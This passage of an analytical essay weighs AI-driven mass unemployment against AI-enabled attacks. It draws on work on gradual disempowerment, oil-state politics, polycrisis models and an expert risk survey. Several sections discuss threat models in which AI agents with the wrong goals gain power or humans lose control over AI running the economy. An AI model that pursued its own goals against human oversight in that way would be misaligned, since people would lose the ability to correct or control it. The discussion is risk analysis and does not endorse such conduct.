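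The government could raise the money by taxing profits, taxing AI use directly, or owning part of the companies. Norway's public fund, which invests its oil revenue, is worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Spending 3% of the fund a year would provide about $9,000 a person, which is useful but not enough to live on in Norway. To pay every adult $25,000 a year at the same rate, an American fund would need about $220 trillion, more than all American households owned in 2025. Public ownership would therefore take a long time to replace wages unless AI made the shares far more valuable, and taxes would have to supply most of the money at first.

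Governments can act quickly when they choose to. Congress passed a $2.2 trillion relief law on March 27, 2020, two weeks after the president declared a national emergency over Covid-19. The law added $600 a week to unemployment benefits, and Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra estimated that about three quarters of eligible workers could receive more from benefits than they had earned at work. Britain paid 80% of the wages of employees whose firms had no work for them, up to £2,500 a month, and the scheme supported 11.7 million jobs. By the measure that counts government benefits, the share of Americans in poverty fell from about 12% in 2019 to about 9% in 2020.

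The help was also temporary. The extra $600 ended after four months, and by 2022, when most of the other support had expired, poverty was back above 12%. Legislators had agreed to pay people for not working because a virus was keeping them at home and employers would soon want them back. Neither reason would apply to a clerk whose work AI did for a few cents. The 2020 payments show that rich countries have the money and administrative means to replace lost wages, but are weaker evidence that governments would keep doing it for decades.

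### How people could lose the power to demand help

That doubt is central to the argument that job loss could be permanent. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of this argument. The title refers to humans losing influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces human participation step by step. Most earlier stories about AI taking control involve a sudden seizure of power, but gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone seizing power. The argument runs as follows, with examples added.

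1. **Large institutions mostly serve people today.** Economies produce food and houses, and governments build roads. Nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. **People keep it that way in two ways.** They vote and choose what to buy. But institutions also need human workers, which gives people influence even when nobody asks their opinion. A tax office can't collect anything if its clerks walk out, and a dictator can't stop a protest if the soldiers refuse to shoot.
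3. **AI weakens both kinds of influence.** People without wages have little money with which to reward one company over another, and nobody notices a strike by people who have no jobs.
4. **AI also pursues bad incentives more effectively.** A company that profits from keeping people on their phones will do it better with AI.
5. **Losses in one part of society spread to the others.** Companies that save money by replacing workers can spend some of it on lobbying and on persuading the public. If this gets them friendlier laws, they make still more money.
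6. **Eventually people can't command resources or influence what happens.** At the extreme, they might not be able to secure what they need to stay alive. Kulveit and colleagues regard this as an existential catastrophe and think that humanity might never recover from it.

This structural harm would take away people's means of undoing it as well as their livelihoods. Today a worker has both a wage and a vote, and if the government cuts benefits, she can live on her wage. If she loses her job to AI and the government taxes AI to support her, she has only the state to rely on. Kulveit and colleagues point out that redistribution puts a much greater burden on the state just as the state stops depending on its citizens for revenue.

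Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would notice AI gradually taking over human roles and stop it, because each step brings real benefits and anyone who refuses to take it loses out to a competitor. A country that kept human officials in every office might fall behind one that did not. By then, AI might also be producing much of the news and entertainment from which people form their opinions. Kulveit and colleagues suggest defenses, such as measuring how much of the economy AI controls, but they describe these as stopgaps and know of no convincing plan.

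Whittlestone uses this argument to conclude that job displacement may be an extreme risk in its own right. She was struck by its point that if AI systems came to make most economic decisions, firms might gradually stop maintaining the infrastructure and supply chains people need to survive, much as a town loses its bus service when too few people can pay the fare. Even if AI did most of the valuable work, this would happen only if people also lost high-level control over the AI systems running the economy. She finds that assumption debatable but reasonable.

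Under her argument, a basic income is not a full remedy, because it gives people money but no power. She suggests asking whether some jobs in politics, the economy and infrastructure should stay in human hands even when AI could do them better. Judges and power grid operators might be examples. There are too few such jobs to employ millions of laid-off clerks, so reserving them for people could preserve humanity's control over its future but do almost nothing for the unemployed.

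### The comparison with oil states

Some countries already get most of their money without needing much work from their citizens. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) use these countries to predict what AI would do to politics. They start from the claim that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten their hold on power. A government funded by income tax has a reason to build schools, because educated citizens earn more and pay more tax. An oil-funded government lacks that reason, since it only needs to export its oil. Many such countries do badly, which economists call the resource curse.

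Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. Oil wells need some workers, and an oil state needs soldiers and officials, but AI and robots could eventually replace all of them. Oil also runs out, which gives its owners a reason to develop other industries. They apply the same reasoning to teaching. A government that gains nothing from educated citizens has no financial reason to pay for schools, though parents may well want human teachers.

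The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which were both desperately poor in the 1970s. Between 1995 and 2014, both countries earned a little over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources, and each was ruled by a single autocrat. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per 1,000 in 2010, and most people lived in extreme poverty while the president's circle kept the money.

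The Omani case makes it hard to argue that resource money inevitably impoverishes people. (*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, a 2026 paper that makes the same comparison with oil states, lists Oman among those where most citizens live in abject poverty, which these figures contradict.) Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to threats to the rulers. Oman's sultan was fighting a rebellion in the south when he began to spend on welfare, and he needed to win people over. This suggests that rulers share wealth with people who can endanger them, which supports half of Drago and Laine's theory. They think AI could also remove that pressure, by helping governments detect every plot and put down revolts with drones.

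Democracies have a better record. Norway had been a stable democracy with honest officials for decades before it found oil, and the United States and Canada stayed democratic while growing rich partly on natural resources. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study in which countries that were already quite democratic escaped the political damage that oil did elsewhere. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Benjamin Smith and David Waldner suggest that the political curse may exist only in certain periods or places.

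The comparison is therefore more worrying for autocracies than for established democracies. But even Norway isn't a close match for a country with mass unemployment, because Norwegians kept working, oil taxes supply only about 30% of the state's revenue, and the government still needs its people as nurses, engineers and soldiers. No democracy has yet faced a situation in which hardly anyone's work was needed.

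### Votes, property and pensions

People who lose their jobs can still vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on the legal responsibility of AI agents, answers the disempowerment argument by saying that people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI. If a majority of voters were out of work, they would have a more obvious shared interest than most majorities do, and they could elect a government that taxed AI companies and paid them an income.

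Pensioners already hold a good deal of political power without working. In 2024 about three quarters of Americans over 65 voted, compared with about half of those under 25, and politicians of both parties are reluctant to cut retirees' pensions. Since 2011 British governments have promised to raise the state pension each year by inflation, average earnings growth or 2.5%, whichever is highest. If political power came only from being useful to employers, retired people would have been the first to lose their benefits.

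Other people without work have done much worse. The main American cash aid program for poor families with children reached 68 of every 100 such families in 1996, the year Congress changed it, and 21 of every 100 by 2020, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities. Poor parents vote less often than pensioners, and many voters think these parents should be working. Pensioners also have working children who would otherwise have to support them, and nearly everyone expects to be old one day. Voters might treat millions of people displaced by AI like pensioners if they expected to end up in the same position, but like welfare recipients if most voters still had jobs.

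Property could protect people too. Robin Hanson, in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), compares living among far more capable machines to choosing a country for one's retirement. A retiree has no skills to sell and mainly wants low prices and laws that protect savings. If the machines relied on the same laws to keep peace among themselves, he thinks, humans could live comfortably on what they owned. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi proposes giving AI systems property as well, so that robbing humans would undermine a system the machines depended on.

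This would be little comfort to people who own almost nothing when their wages stop. It also assumes that the state will keep enforcing property rights for people it doesn't need. Someone who loses her savings today can still work, but someone who had only savings to live on could starve.

The most detailed criticism is in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of online notes that its author describes as very rough. The author argues that if wages vanish, the income will go to human owners of capital. Even if AI systems earned money themselves, governments could tax away more than half of it. On this view, a few people would become extremely powerful, but humanity would not lose control as long as AI systems did what their owners wanted. The author can't see how a few dozen heads of government and company bosses, each with a truthful AI adviser, would all gradually lose power without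 noticing. The author guesses that everyone losing power despite well-behaved AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong aims.

This seems right about the people at the top. A reply to the post suggests that they might keep power only in name, as British kings did. Officials still collect taxes on behalf of His Majesty, who has no say in how the government spends them. But another commenter points out that kings did not lose their power unnoticed. Charles I fought a civil war over it and Parliament had him beheaded.

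A dismissed clerk, however, can no longer make anyone restore her income, whether power has passed to machines or to 50 billionaires. Amodei worries about the billionaires. In his view, democracy rests on the economy's need for the population as a whole, and the bargain may fail if that need disappears. He notes that John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of US output in his day, and that the richest person in January 2026 already had a larger share. He also warns billionaires that if they don't support a well-designed tax, they will get a bad one "designed by a mob", but this gives them a reason to act only if they still have cause to fear a mob.

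Beren (2025) replies in *Gradual Disempowerment Might Not Be So Bad* that most people have almost no influence now. Distant officials and bankers decide whether they can afford a house, and a single vote hardly ever decides an election. This is true of individuals, but ten million people who stop work on the same day can bring down a government. Economy-wide job loss would take away this collective power, which people seldom use but governments have to consider.

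*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls disempowerment permanent only if people lose both their influence and every realistic means of getting it back. A country with 40% unemployment, free elections and independent courts would not meet this test, however much its people suffered. It would come closer if its rulers postponed elections and an automated police force prevented protest. The argument that the loss would be permanent also depends on AI continuing to improve without a long interruption, an assumption that *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) finds in several accounts of gradual disempowerment. If progress stalled while a third of the economy's work still required people, they would keep some bargaining power.

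In a working democracy, mass unemployment would probably be reversible for a while, but it could become permanent later. The danger of permanence comes from a chain of political failures after the jobs have gone. Each failure is avoidable, so a permanent outcome is much less likely than job loss itself, though nobody has a sound estimate of how much less likely. Permanent mass unemployment would belong with extinction in Bostrom's grid.

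### Speed and warning

A slow harm should be easier to stop. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives this as a reason to leave the problem for later, because people will understand it better once it has begun and will have powerful AI to help them. With a fast-spreading virus, most of the useful preparation has to come before the attack, because travelers may already have carried the disease to several continents by the time doctors recognize it.

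People often respond faster to sudden harms. When Covid suddenly closed workplaces, Congress passed aid within weeks. Competition from Chinese imports eliminated perhaps 2 million US jobs between 1999 and 2011, but the losses came gradually and were concentrated in certain towns. Congress passed nothing comparable for those workers. A program for workers who lost their jobs to trade had existed since 1962, but it paid far less to the affected areas than disability insurance did. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson (2021) found that employment and incomes in the hardest-hit places were still depressed in 2019.

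The weakness in entry-level hiring that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found looks more like the import shock than like Covid. No factory closes and nobody receives a layoff notice, so workers have little evidence of harm to show politicians. A sudden wave of layoffs would hurt more at first, but it might be easier to reverse, because it would force politicians to decide how to respond while displaced workers still had savings, unions and recent employers.

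Governments also have no obvious deadline for acting. Taxes on personal income and payrolls supplied about 84% of US federal revenue in 2024, and corporate taxes about 11%. If those shares slowly reversed, each year's budget would look much like the last. Drago and Laine suggest watching for this shift as a sign that the curse they describe is taking hold. The token-tax paper argues for passing a tax on AI use before governments lose the incentive to care for their citizens. One critic in an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* thinks its scenario is unlikely because certain safeguards will probably hold, but agrees that they would be hard to restore once lost.

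Legislatures could avoid this problem by passing a law before anyone needs it. Since 1970 the United States has had extended unemployment benefits that start automatically in states where unemployment passes a set level. A similar law could raise taxes on AI profits and pay out the money whenever the share of adults in work, or the share of national income going to workers, fell below a set level. A later legislature could still repeal the law, but it would have to openly take money from people who were already receiving it.

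## Whether the two harms are separate

A government preparing for both harms has to divide its money and attention between them. Some writers on AI think it is a mistake to treat the two as competing priorities. They argue that the same advance in AI would bring both, that both could arrive at about the same time, or that each would make the other worse.

### A common cause

Katja Grace's *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same* (2026) assumes that people will build AI that does everything better than humans, that they will turn it into agents that independently pursue their own goals, and that those goals will be the wrong ones. Such agents might kill everyone, but Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, regards that as an extreme way of using superior ability. More capable people usually get their way by earning salaries, investing, making alliances and winning political arguments,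 and AI agents could do the same. She finds it implausible that people could be unemployable and still do well at persuasion and political strategy.

Grace concedes that if people lost only their jobs, the result would be "an excruciating upheaval on a massive scale" but probably not extinction. She makes a similar point in another essay from April 2026, writing that a vast new supply of mental labor seems good on its own, and that a more unequal distribution of it seems bad but not fatal. She sees the danger as both happening at once, with most of that labor ending up with AI systems that have the wrong values.

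In *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, Grace mainly argues that the two would have the same cause. One reader replied that total unemployment would not kill everyone, because even if one person controlled every AI system, that person's family would still have plenty to eat. Another objected that if a rogue AI launched nuclear weapons, unemployment would not be what killed people. Both are right that unemployment need not cause extinction, but this is compatible with Grace's argument that they would share a cause.

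A more important limit here is that her argument concerns AI agents with goals of their own. A terrorist who asks a chatbot for help with a virus and an insurer that replaces its clerks both need an AI that does what they want. If job loss and targeted misuse have a common cause, it must be AI's capabilities, regardless of its goals.

Computer security offers good evidence that some of the skills that make a model useful to employers also make it useful to attackers. Anthropic did not train Claude Mythos Preview on security tasks, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Its hacking skill came from training in coding, reasoning and working independently, which employers would also pay for. A developer would therefore find it hard to build a model that was excellent at programming but poor at hacking. The connection is looser in biology, since a developer could leave much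 of virology out of a model's training data without making it worse at settling insurance claims.

Some people who debate AI risk online go further than Grace and consider technological unemployment the main danger. Like Drago and Laine, they think societies look after people largely because people produce things of value. They add that if humans stayed competitive at most tasks, even a selfish AI would rather trade with them or enslave them than kill them.

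Critics reply that being unemployed differs from being uncompetitive. A retired couple with a good pension have no jobs and live well. Someone who is worse than AI at everything may still have a job, because of comparative advantage, but earn too little to eat. A landowner who is worse than a machine at every task could still live on rent for as long as AI respected property rights. On this view, the real danger is that AI would take the land by force. Critics would class that as an attack, just as an invasion is an attack even if the two countries could have traded instead.

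The critics are right about the word, but the landowner in their example is not typical. The poorest half of people own about 2% of the world's wealth, so most of them would have little to live on if their labor lost its value.

### Which harm would come first

In *“Technological unemployment” AI vs. “most important century” AI*, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, doubts that mass job loss is a much nearer problem than threats to human survival, though it often sounds like one. He expects that if AI replaced more than 3 million American truck drivers, they would find other jobs, as displaced workers have before. To keep them out of work for good, AI would have to outperform them at nearly every job, including looking after the elderly and working on small farms.

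He thinks this might take human-level language, logic, social skill and fine motor control. An AI with these abilities would probably not be far from one that could do the work of scientists and engineers, which could speed up research enormously and perhaps lead to human extinction. The AI scientist might even come first, because research requires less dexterity and less contact with people than caring for someone.

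Karnofsky's argument applies to lasting unemployment among people of every skill level. He sets temporary displacement aside because he sees no reason to think it would differ much from ordinary job turnover. But if AI displaced 30 million office workers within three years, they would suffer badly even if most eventually found work as carers or electricians. A shock of that size would not require robots that can do manual work such as picking fruit, so it could come well before the dangers he has in mind.

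In March 2025, Carlini ranked several harms by how capable AI models would have to be for each to happen. He thought large-scale phishing, in which criminals send each victim a convincing personal message, would require models only slightly better than those available then. He thought mass unemployment would require much better models, and helping one person make a bioweapon would require even better ones.

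He seems to have been right to put cyberattacks first. The rest of his order looks doubtful, because by Anthropic's assessment Mythos 5.1 could already help people make known weapons in the fall of 2026, when US unemployment was about 4%.

One likely reason is that an attacker has to succeed only once and may not care about the cost, while an employer needs software that does the job reliably every day for less than a worker's pay. *Five misunderstandings about AI's labor impacts* warns against confusing what AI can do with what it can do cost-effectively, and against assuming that employment falls in step with automation. If workers can keep moving to the tasks that remain, employment might hardly change until AI takes over the last of those tasks, and then drop quickly.

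Low unemployment is weak evidence that mass job loss is far away. Karnofsky gives a good reason to prepare for both harms at the same time, though he doesn't show that they will arrive together.

### Slow damage and a sudden trigger

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe. A decisive risk is a sudden, large event that wipes out humanity or ruins its prospects, such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions that weaken society until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

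Her example, set in 2040, includes both job loss and an attack. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Companies have resisted the taxes needed for an adequate basic income, and fake news and surveillance have destroyed people's trust in one another. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread and regional conflicts grow into wars.

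Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites Covid as a local crisis that quickly became global. But most economies recovered from Covid within a few years, partly because connected countries could share vaccines. Her scenario of blackouts across three continents also doesn't show how much the lost jobs contributed, because such blackouts would be a catastrophe even with full employment. A better test would be an attack that a healthy society could survive but a weakened one could not.

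Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, breaks a similar idea into three claims. AI will cause several kinds of harm, the harms will interact so that the total is much worse than the sum of each alone, and the total will be large enough to cause an existential catastrophe. A "polycrisis" is a set of crises that make one another worse in this way. Adam Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks the main mechanism is that some harms leave society less able to deal with others. He describes four ways this could happen:

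- Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest that weakens the state.
- Repeated attacks could use up money, staff and public patience.
- Rich people could protect themselves with private hospitals and gated communities, and so feel less need to act.
- Disinformation could make it harder for people to agree on what is wrong.

Bales argues only that a polycrisis is plausible enough to investigate. He deliberately concentrates on what could go wrong and leaves out most of what might prevent it, such as AI that helps defenders more than attackers. His paper therefore identifies connections to check, some of which have much better evidence than others.

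### From lost jobs to attacks

Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, suggest that unemployment among educated people could increase the number of skilled people willing to commit atrocities. One of the studies they cite, by Efraim Benmelech, Claude Berrebi and Esteban Klor, found that when unemployment was high, terrorist groups were able to recruit better-educated Palestinian suicide bombers and send them against more important targets.

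Other evidence suggests that higher unemployment does not always lead to more attacks. In *Do Working Men Rebel?* (2011), Eli Berman and colleagues found fewer insurgent attacks on government and allied forces where unemployment was higher in Iraq, Afghanistan and the Philippines. Aum Shinrikyo recruited trained scientists and attacked Tokyo when Japan's unemployment was only about 3%. It is therefore uncertain whether mass job loss would produce more attackers.

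The connection between economic hardship and unrest is stronger. Jacopo Ponticelli and Hans-Joachim Voth studied European countries from 1919 to 2008 and found that cuts in government spending tended to bring more riots, demonstrations and strikes. Bales cites broader histories by Peter Turchin and by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson to argue that inequality has repeatedly destabilized states. In his account, ambitious people who can't join the elite lead a discontented public against it. This reading of history is plausible but much harder to test than the effect of a budget cut.

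Economic crises can also weaken the services that would respond to an attack. Kaiser Health News and the Associated Press reported in 2020 that American state and local health departments had lost at least 38,000 jobs since the 2008 recession. Many of those departments then lacked the staff to trace Covid infections. Similar cuts could follow if AI replaced taxpaying workers and legislators did not tax the new profits. A government that taxed those profits might have more to spend on hospitals than before.

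### From attacks to lost jobs

A pandemic can destroy jobs. US unemployment rose from 3.5% in February 2020 to nearly 15% in April. Most of those jobs came back, but a pandemic might also encourage firms to replace people permanently, since machines don't catch viruses. Tahsin Saadi Sedik and Jiae Yoo of the International Monetary Fund found in 2021 that earlier epidemics had sped up the adoption of industrial robots, especially when the epidemic was severe and the economy shrank.

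Cyberattacks have destroyed far fewer jobs than mass unemployment would. The British haulage group KNP collapsed after a ransomware attack in 2023, and about 700 people lost their jobs. The carmaker Jaguar Land Rover survived a much larger attack in 2025, which stopped its production for about five weeks and hurt thousands of other businesses. To cause economy-wide job loss, attackers would have to keep many such firms closed until they went bankrupt.

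Whether attacks wear down a society's defenses also depends on their scale. Bales points out that British hospitals had little spare capacity at the peaks of Covid and would have struggled with a second emergency. He also mentions WannaCry, malicious software that disrupted the National Health Service in 2017 at an eventual cost of £92 million. That is less than a thousandth of what England spends on the service in a year. One attack of that size would not exhaust a rich country, but hundreds might.

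### When one harm reduces the other

Bales acknowledges that a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms. An attack could have the same effect. If a virus designed with AI killed 50,000 people, governments might restrict the most capable models, which might let some clerks keep their jobs.

Sterri and Skjelbred want to use the opposite connection. They propose that people worried about human extinction use workers' anger at automation to win an international ban on advanced AI research. They think this would work only if many jobs disappear quickly, because workers who lose their jobs gradually tend to blame themselves and governments can calm them with small concessions. They write that the strategy might even mean supporting faster automation in the short run and opposing policies that soften its effects. They admit that it is ethically dubious and could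 backfire by making misuse, authoritarian rule or war more likely.

They also consider the objection that AI will become dangerous before it displaces enough workers to cause a revolt. They reply that investors will pay for ever more powerful models only if each generation earns money, so rapid automation will probably come before AI that threatens human survival. Even if that is right, the reply works badly for misuse, because models that could help attackers arrived while unemployment was low.

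### Cases where the harms come apart

An AI-enabled attack could be a catastrophe without mass job loss before it. Suppose three people with biology degrees had used a 2026 AI model to make and release a virus that killed 200,000 people that November. Rainey (2026) reported in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the US labor force had shrunk by 1 million over the year and wages had risen less than prices, but one economist he quoted thought the economy was at or very near full employment. Neither wage insurance nor a tax on AI would have prevented the attack.

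Suppose that in 2045 AI does all the paid work, the government pays every adult $80,000 a year, and developers keep dangerous abilities away from anyone who would misuse them. Everyone is out of work, but nobody is poor or under attack. Some people miss their jobs, as some retirees do. Grace accepts that unemployment could come without extinction if people managed to build AI that cared about them in the right way. This might not last, since everyone would depend on whoever controlled the payments, which is the concern behind gradual disempowerment. But the example shows that the same AI abilities can lead to very different outcomes.

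The outcome of each harm depends on safeguards that work only against that harm. Access controls and DNA screening make an attack harder, while income support protects people who lose their jobs. A country could easily have one set of safeguards without the other.

### Adding up risks that are connected

In the earlier example, the pandemic causes the loss of 600 million life-years and the job loss does harm equivalent to losing 1 billion, and each has a 2% chance of happening in the next decade. Their expected harms add up to 32 million life-years. This sum is correct even if the two events tend to happen together, provided that neither makes the other worse. Correlation changes how often they coincide but not their expected total, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages.

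The sum is too low if the two catastrophes do extra damage when they happen together. For example, a government weakened by mass unemployment might be unable to distribute vaccines, and another 2 billion life-years might be lost as a result. The expected harm then depends on the chance that both happen, which the table gives under three invented assumptions.

| Assumption | Chance of attack | Chance of job loss | Chance of both | Expected harm (millions of life-year equivalents) |
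|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two are independent | 2% | 2% | 0.04% | 33 |
| Both require very capable AI, which has a 20% chance of arriving; each then has a 10% chance | 2% | 2% | 0.2% | 36 |
| The same, but job loss triples the chance of an attack | 2.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 46 |

A common cause alone makes it five times as likely that both harms occur, because they are possible only in the same fifth of futures. This adds little to the expected harm here, since they still rarely occur together. The larger increase comes from assuming that job loss triples the chance of an attack, and the evidence for that connection is mixed. If mass unemployment instead led to a ban on advanced AI, the two harms could be less likely to occur together than in the first row.

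Adding the two chances can also mislead. The sum gives a 4% chance of at least one catastrophe, which is nearly right in the first two rows. If the two events always happened together, the chance would be only 2%, but any catastrophe would involve both harms.

Forecasters also risk counting the connection twice. Their estimate of the chance of an engineered epidemic in 2035 should already reflect the possibility of high unemployment by then, so raising it again because job loss makes attacks more likely would be a mistake.

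The connection matters most for measures that act on the common cause. If an international agreement halved the 20% chance that very capable AI arrives within the decade, it would prevent 23 million of the expected 46 million in the last row. A labor ministry that considered only job loss would credit the agreement with 10 million, and a health ministry that considered only attacks would credit it with about 7 million. Adding their figures would still leave out the 6 million that comes from preventing both harms at once. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, by contrast, would make an attack less likely but would not help a billion people without work. The government would still have to decide how much to spend on screening and how much on replacing lost wages.

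## How experts and the public rank the two risks

Specialists in AI risk tend to rank attacks above job loss, but the gap is narrow and partly due to how researchers ask the question. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 specialists to rate 24 dangers of AI on one scale. The list included weapons and cyberattacks, as well as a category close to job loss.

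The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and read one another's anonymous answers in between. The first round took place in September 2025. In October and November, the experts saw the group's earlier answers and written reasons, and could change their own answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. The panel came from 37 countries, though about 79% lived in Europe or North America. About 45% worked at universities and 4% at leading AI companies.

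For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm that AI might cause by late 2030. The two lowest levels involve no deaths. "Substantial" harm means up to 99 deaths or losses of $1 million to $100 million, and "severe" harm means up to a million deaths or losses of $100 million to $10 billion. "Catastrophic" harm means more than a million deaths, losses of at least $100 billion, or comparable damage to society, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. An expert who put 20 points on the top level gave a 20% chance of catastrophe within five years.

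The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organizations add no new safeguards against AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

| | Weapons and cyberattacks | Inequality and unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| Experts who claimed knowledge of the risk | 84 | 66 |
| Average chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 21% | Between 11% and about 19% |
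| Average chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations | 12% | 11% |
| Share of all experts who put it among their top three concerns | 26.8% | At most 21.6% |

The two less exact entries follow from other results. Saeri and colleagues list the four risks whose chance of catastrophe fell most with mitigations, by 8 to 10 percentage points. Inequality and unemployment is not one of them, so its chance of catastrophe without mitigations can't have been much above 19%. It also ranked below the fifth most common top concern, which 21.6% of the experts chose.

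### How firm the estimates are

Under pragmatic mitigations, the figures for the two risks differ by one percentage point. The margin of error around the 21% for weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15% to 28%, and the margins around the other figures are probably wide too, so a one-point difference is almost no evidence of which catastrophe is more likely.

Different people also rated the two risks, because experts assessed only the risks they said they knew about. Someone who studies cyberattacks may consider them more dangerous than other people do, and the same could be true of someone who studies inequality. The question about top concerns avoids this problem, since all 272 experts chose from the full list. If they had chosen at random, 12.5% of them would have picked each risk. More than twice that share picked weapons and cyberattacks, the most for any risk.

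Asking the experts to divide probability among five severity levels may have raised all their estimates of catastrophe. In 2005 the decision researchers Craig Fox and Robert Clemen showed that people who divide probability among several categories tend to drift toward an equal split. With five levels, an equal split puts 20% on catastrophe, close to the 21% the experts gave for weapons and cyberattacks. They were not simply guessing, because their average severity for this risk, with the levels numbered from 1 to 5, was 3.49, while an equal split would give 3.0. But some drift toward an equal split would help explain why they gave all 24 risks, even exposure to toxic content, at least a 5% chance of catastrophe under pragmatic mitigations.

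Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. If those 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85% (1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 0.85). Saeri and colleagues warn against such conclusions because catastrophes would probably tend to occur together. Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* also quotes Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, as saying, "We're not saying these things are definitely going to happen."

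A larger survey also found similar levels of concern about the two kinds of harm. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers how much concern various scenarios deserved. About 73% thought that dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern, and about 71% thought the same about AI making economic inequality worse.

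### What the experts were rating

Saeri and colleagues use the word "unemployment" in their short chart label for this risk, but the label the experts saw was "Increased inequality and decline in employment quality". The description beneath it mentioned automated jobs, worse jobs, and workers who depend on exploitative employers. An expert could therefore have imagined a world in which nearly everyone works but software sets their hours and their pay keeps falling. The 11% is not an estimate of economy-wide job loss, which is only one way this risk could become catastrophic.

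Two other categories cover parts of the same problem. One is the concentration of power and wealth among those who own AI, which the experts gave an 18% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. The other is the devaluation of human effort. One panellist who chose it as a top concern wrote about "a slow burn effect of mass labor displacement". People who feared mass unemployment could have voted for any of the three categories, so the share for inequality and unemployment probably understates how many people feared it.

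The category for attacks is also broad, covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, autonomous weapons, explosives and national military programs. A war fought with AI-guided drones could kill a million people without involving a terrorist or a hacker. Some fear of attacks also went into a separate category, dangerous capabilities, which covers AI systems able to cause mass harm through misuse, accident or goals of their own. This category had the highest chance of catastrophe under business as usual, 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI that helped someone make a bioweapon could plausibly belong in either category.

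### A million engineers

The experts judged severity across ten areas of harm listed in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, including physical harm, property damage, financial loss, civil rights, democracy and privacy. Livelihoods are not on the list, so experts who wanted to count lost jobs would mostly have had to treat them as a financial loss. MIT FutureTech, the research group that helped run the study, told experts to use the highest severity level that any one kind of harm reached, so a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe even if nobody died.

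One panellist called the question "severely flawed" for this reason. If a million software engineers who earn $100,000 each are out of work for a year, they lose $100 billion:

1,000,000 × $100,000 = $100,000,000,000

A loss of $100 billion is exactly the threshold for a catastrophe, yet the panellist thought such a loss "entirely possible in benign or flourishing paths for the future". It would hurt the engineers, but it is only about 0.3% of what the United States produces in a year. The scale's description of that level begins at "economic collapse", which is much worse.

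Ordinary unemployment already costs more than this threshold. In November 2026, 6.9 million Americans were unemployed, although the unemployment rate was only 4.0%. If each of them would otherwise earn $50,000 a year, they were losing pay at a rate of $345 billion a year. Because losses in a healthy labor market exceed the threshold three times over, it is too low to identify a catastrophe.

The question did not specify whether to add up losses over the five years. If they are added up, 400,000 workers who each lose $50,000 a year, or about one in 9,000 of the world's workers, are enough to reach the $100 billion threshold. Experts who counted wages this way would have put the chance of catastrophe close to 100%. The average was at most about 19%, so most of the panel cannot have done so. Most probably had something nearer to an economic collapse in mind, though a few may have been adding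 up salaries.

The sum is more useful with a clear baseline for the engineers' income that year. Using their old pay as the baseline gives the full $100 billion. But suppose 100,000 of them would have lost their jobs even without AI, and the other 900,000 find new work after six months at $80,000 a year. Each of the 900,000 then loses $50,000 in the first half of the year and $10,000 in the second, so AI costs them $54 billion in total.

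That figure falls between two levels of the scale, because severe losses end at $10 billion and catastrophic ones start at $100 billion. The gap appeared when the researchers raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion in response to a pilot test, since some existing harms already exceed that amount every year. The panellist who gave the engineers example asked which level to choose for losses in between. Experts who expected such losses had to round them up or down.

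One could also subtract what employers and their customers save, but then mass unemployment might never count as a harm as long as output kept growing. The fairest comparison is with what would have happened to the same people without AI. It excludes jobs that would have disappeared anyway, and it doesn't offset one person's losses with another's gains. But nobody can observe the world without AI, so the number of engineers who would have kept their jobs is always an estimate.

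Another panellist raised the same problem about biased AI systems. The panellist's example was a formula that overestimates how well some patients' kidneys work, so that they miss out on transplants. Whether the formula harmed them depends on what doctors would have used instead. Doctors might have ordered a more accurate blood test, or the patients' insurance might not have covered one.

The estimate for attacks also depends on a baseline, because criminals would have stolen much of the money without AI. One panellist argued that cyberattacks involving AI already far exceed "the $20b per year catastrophic economic impact level", which adds up to the $100 billion threshold over five years. But the panellist was counting all the losses from those attacks, rather than only the extra losses caused by AI.

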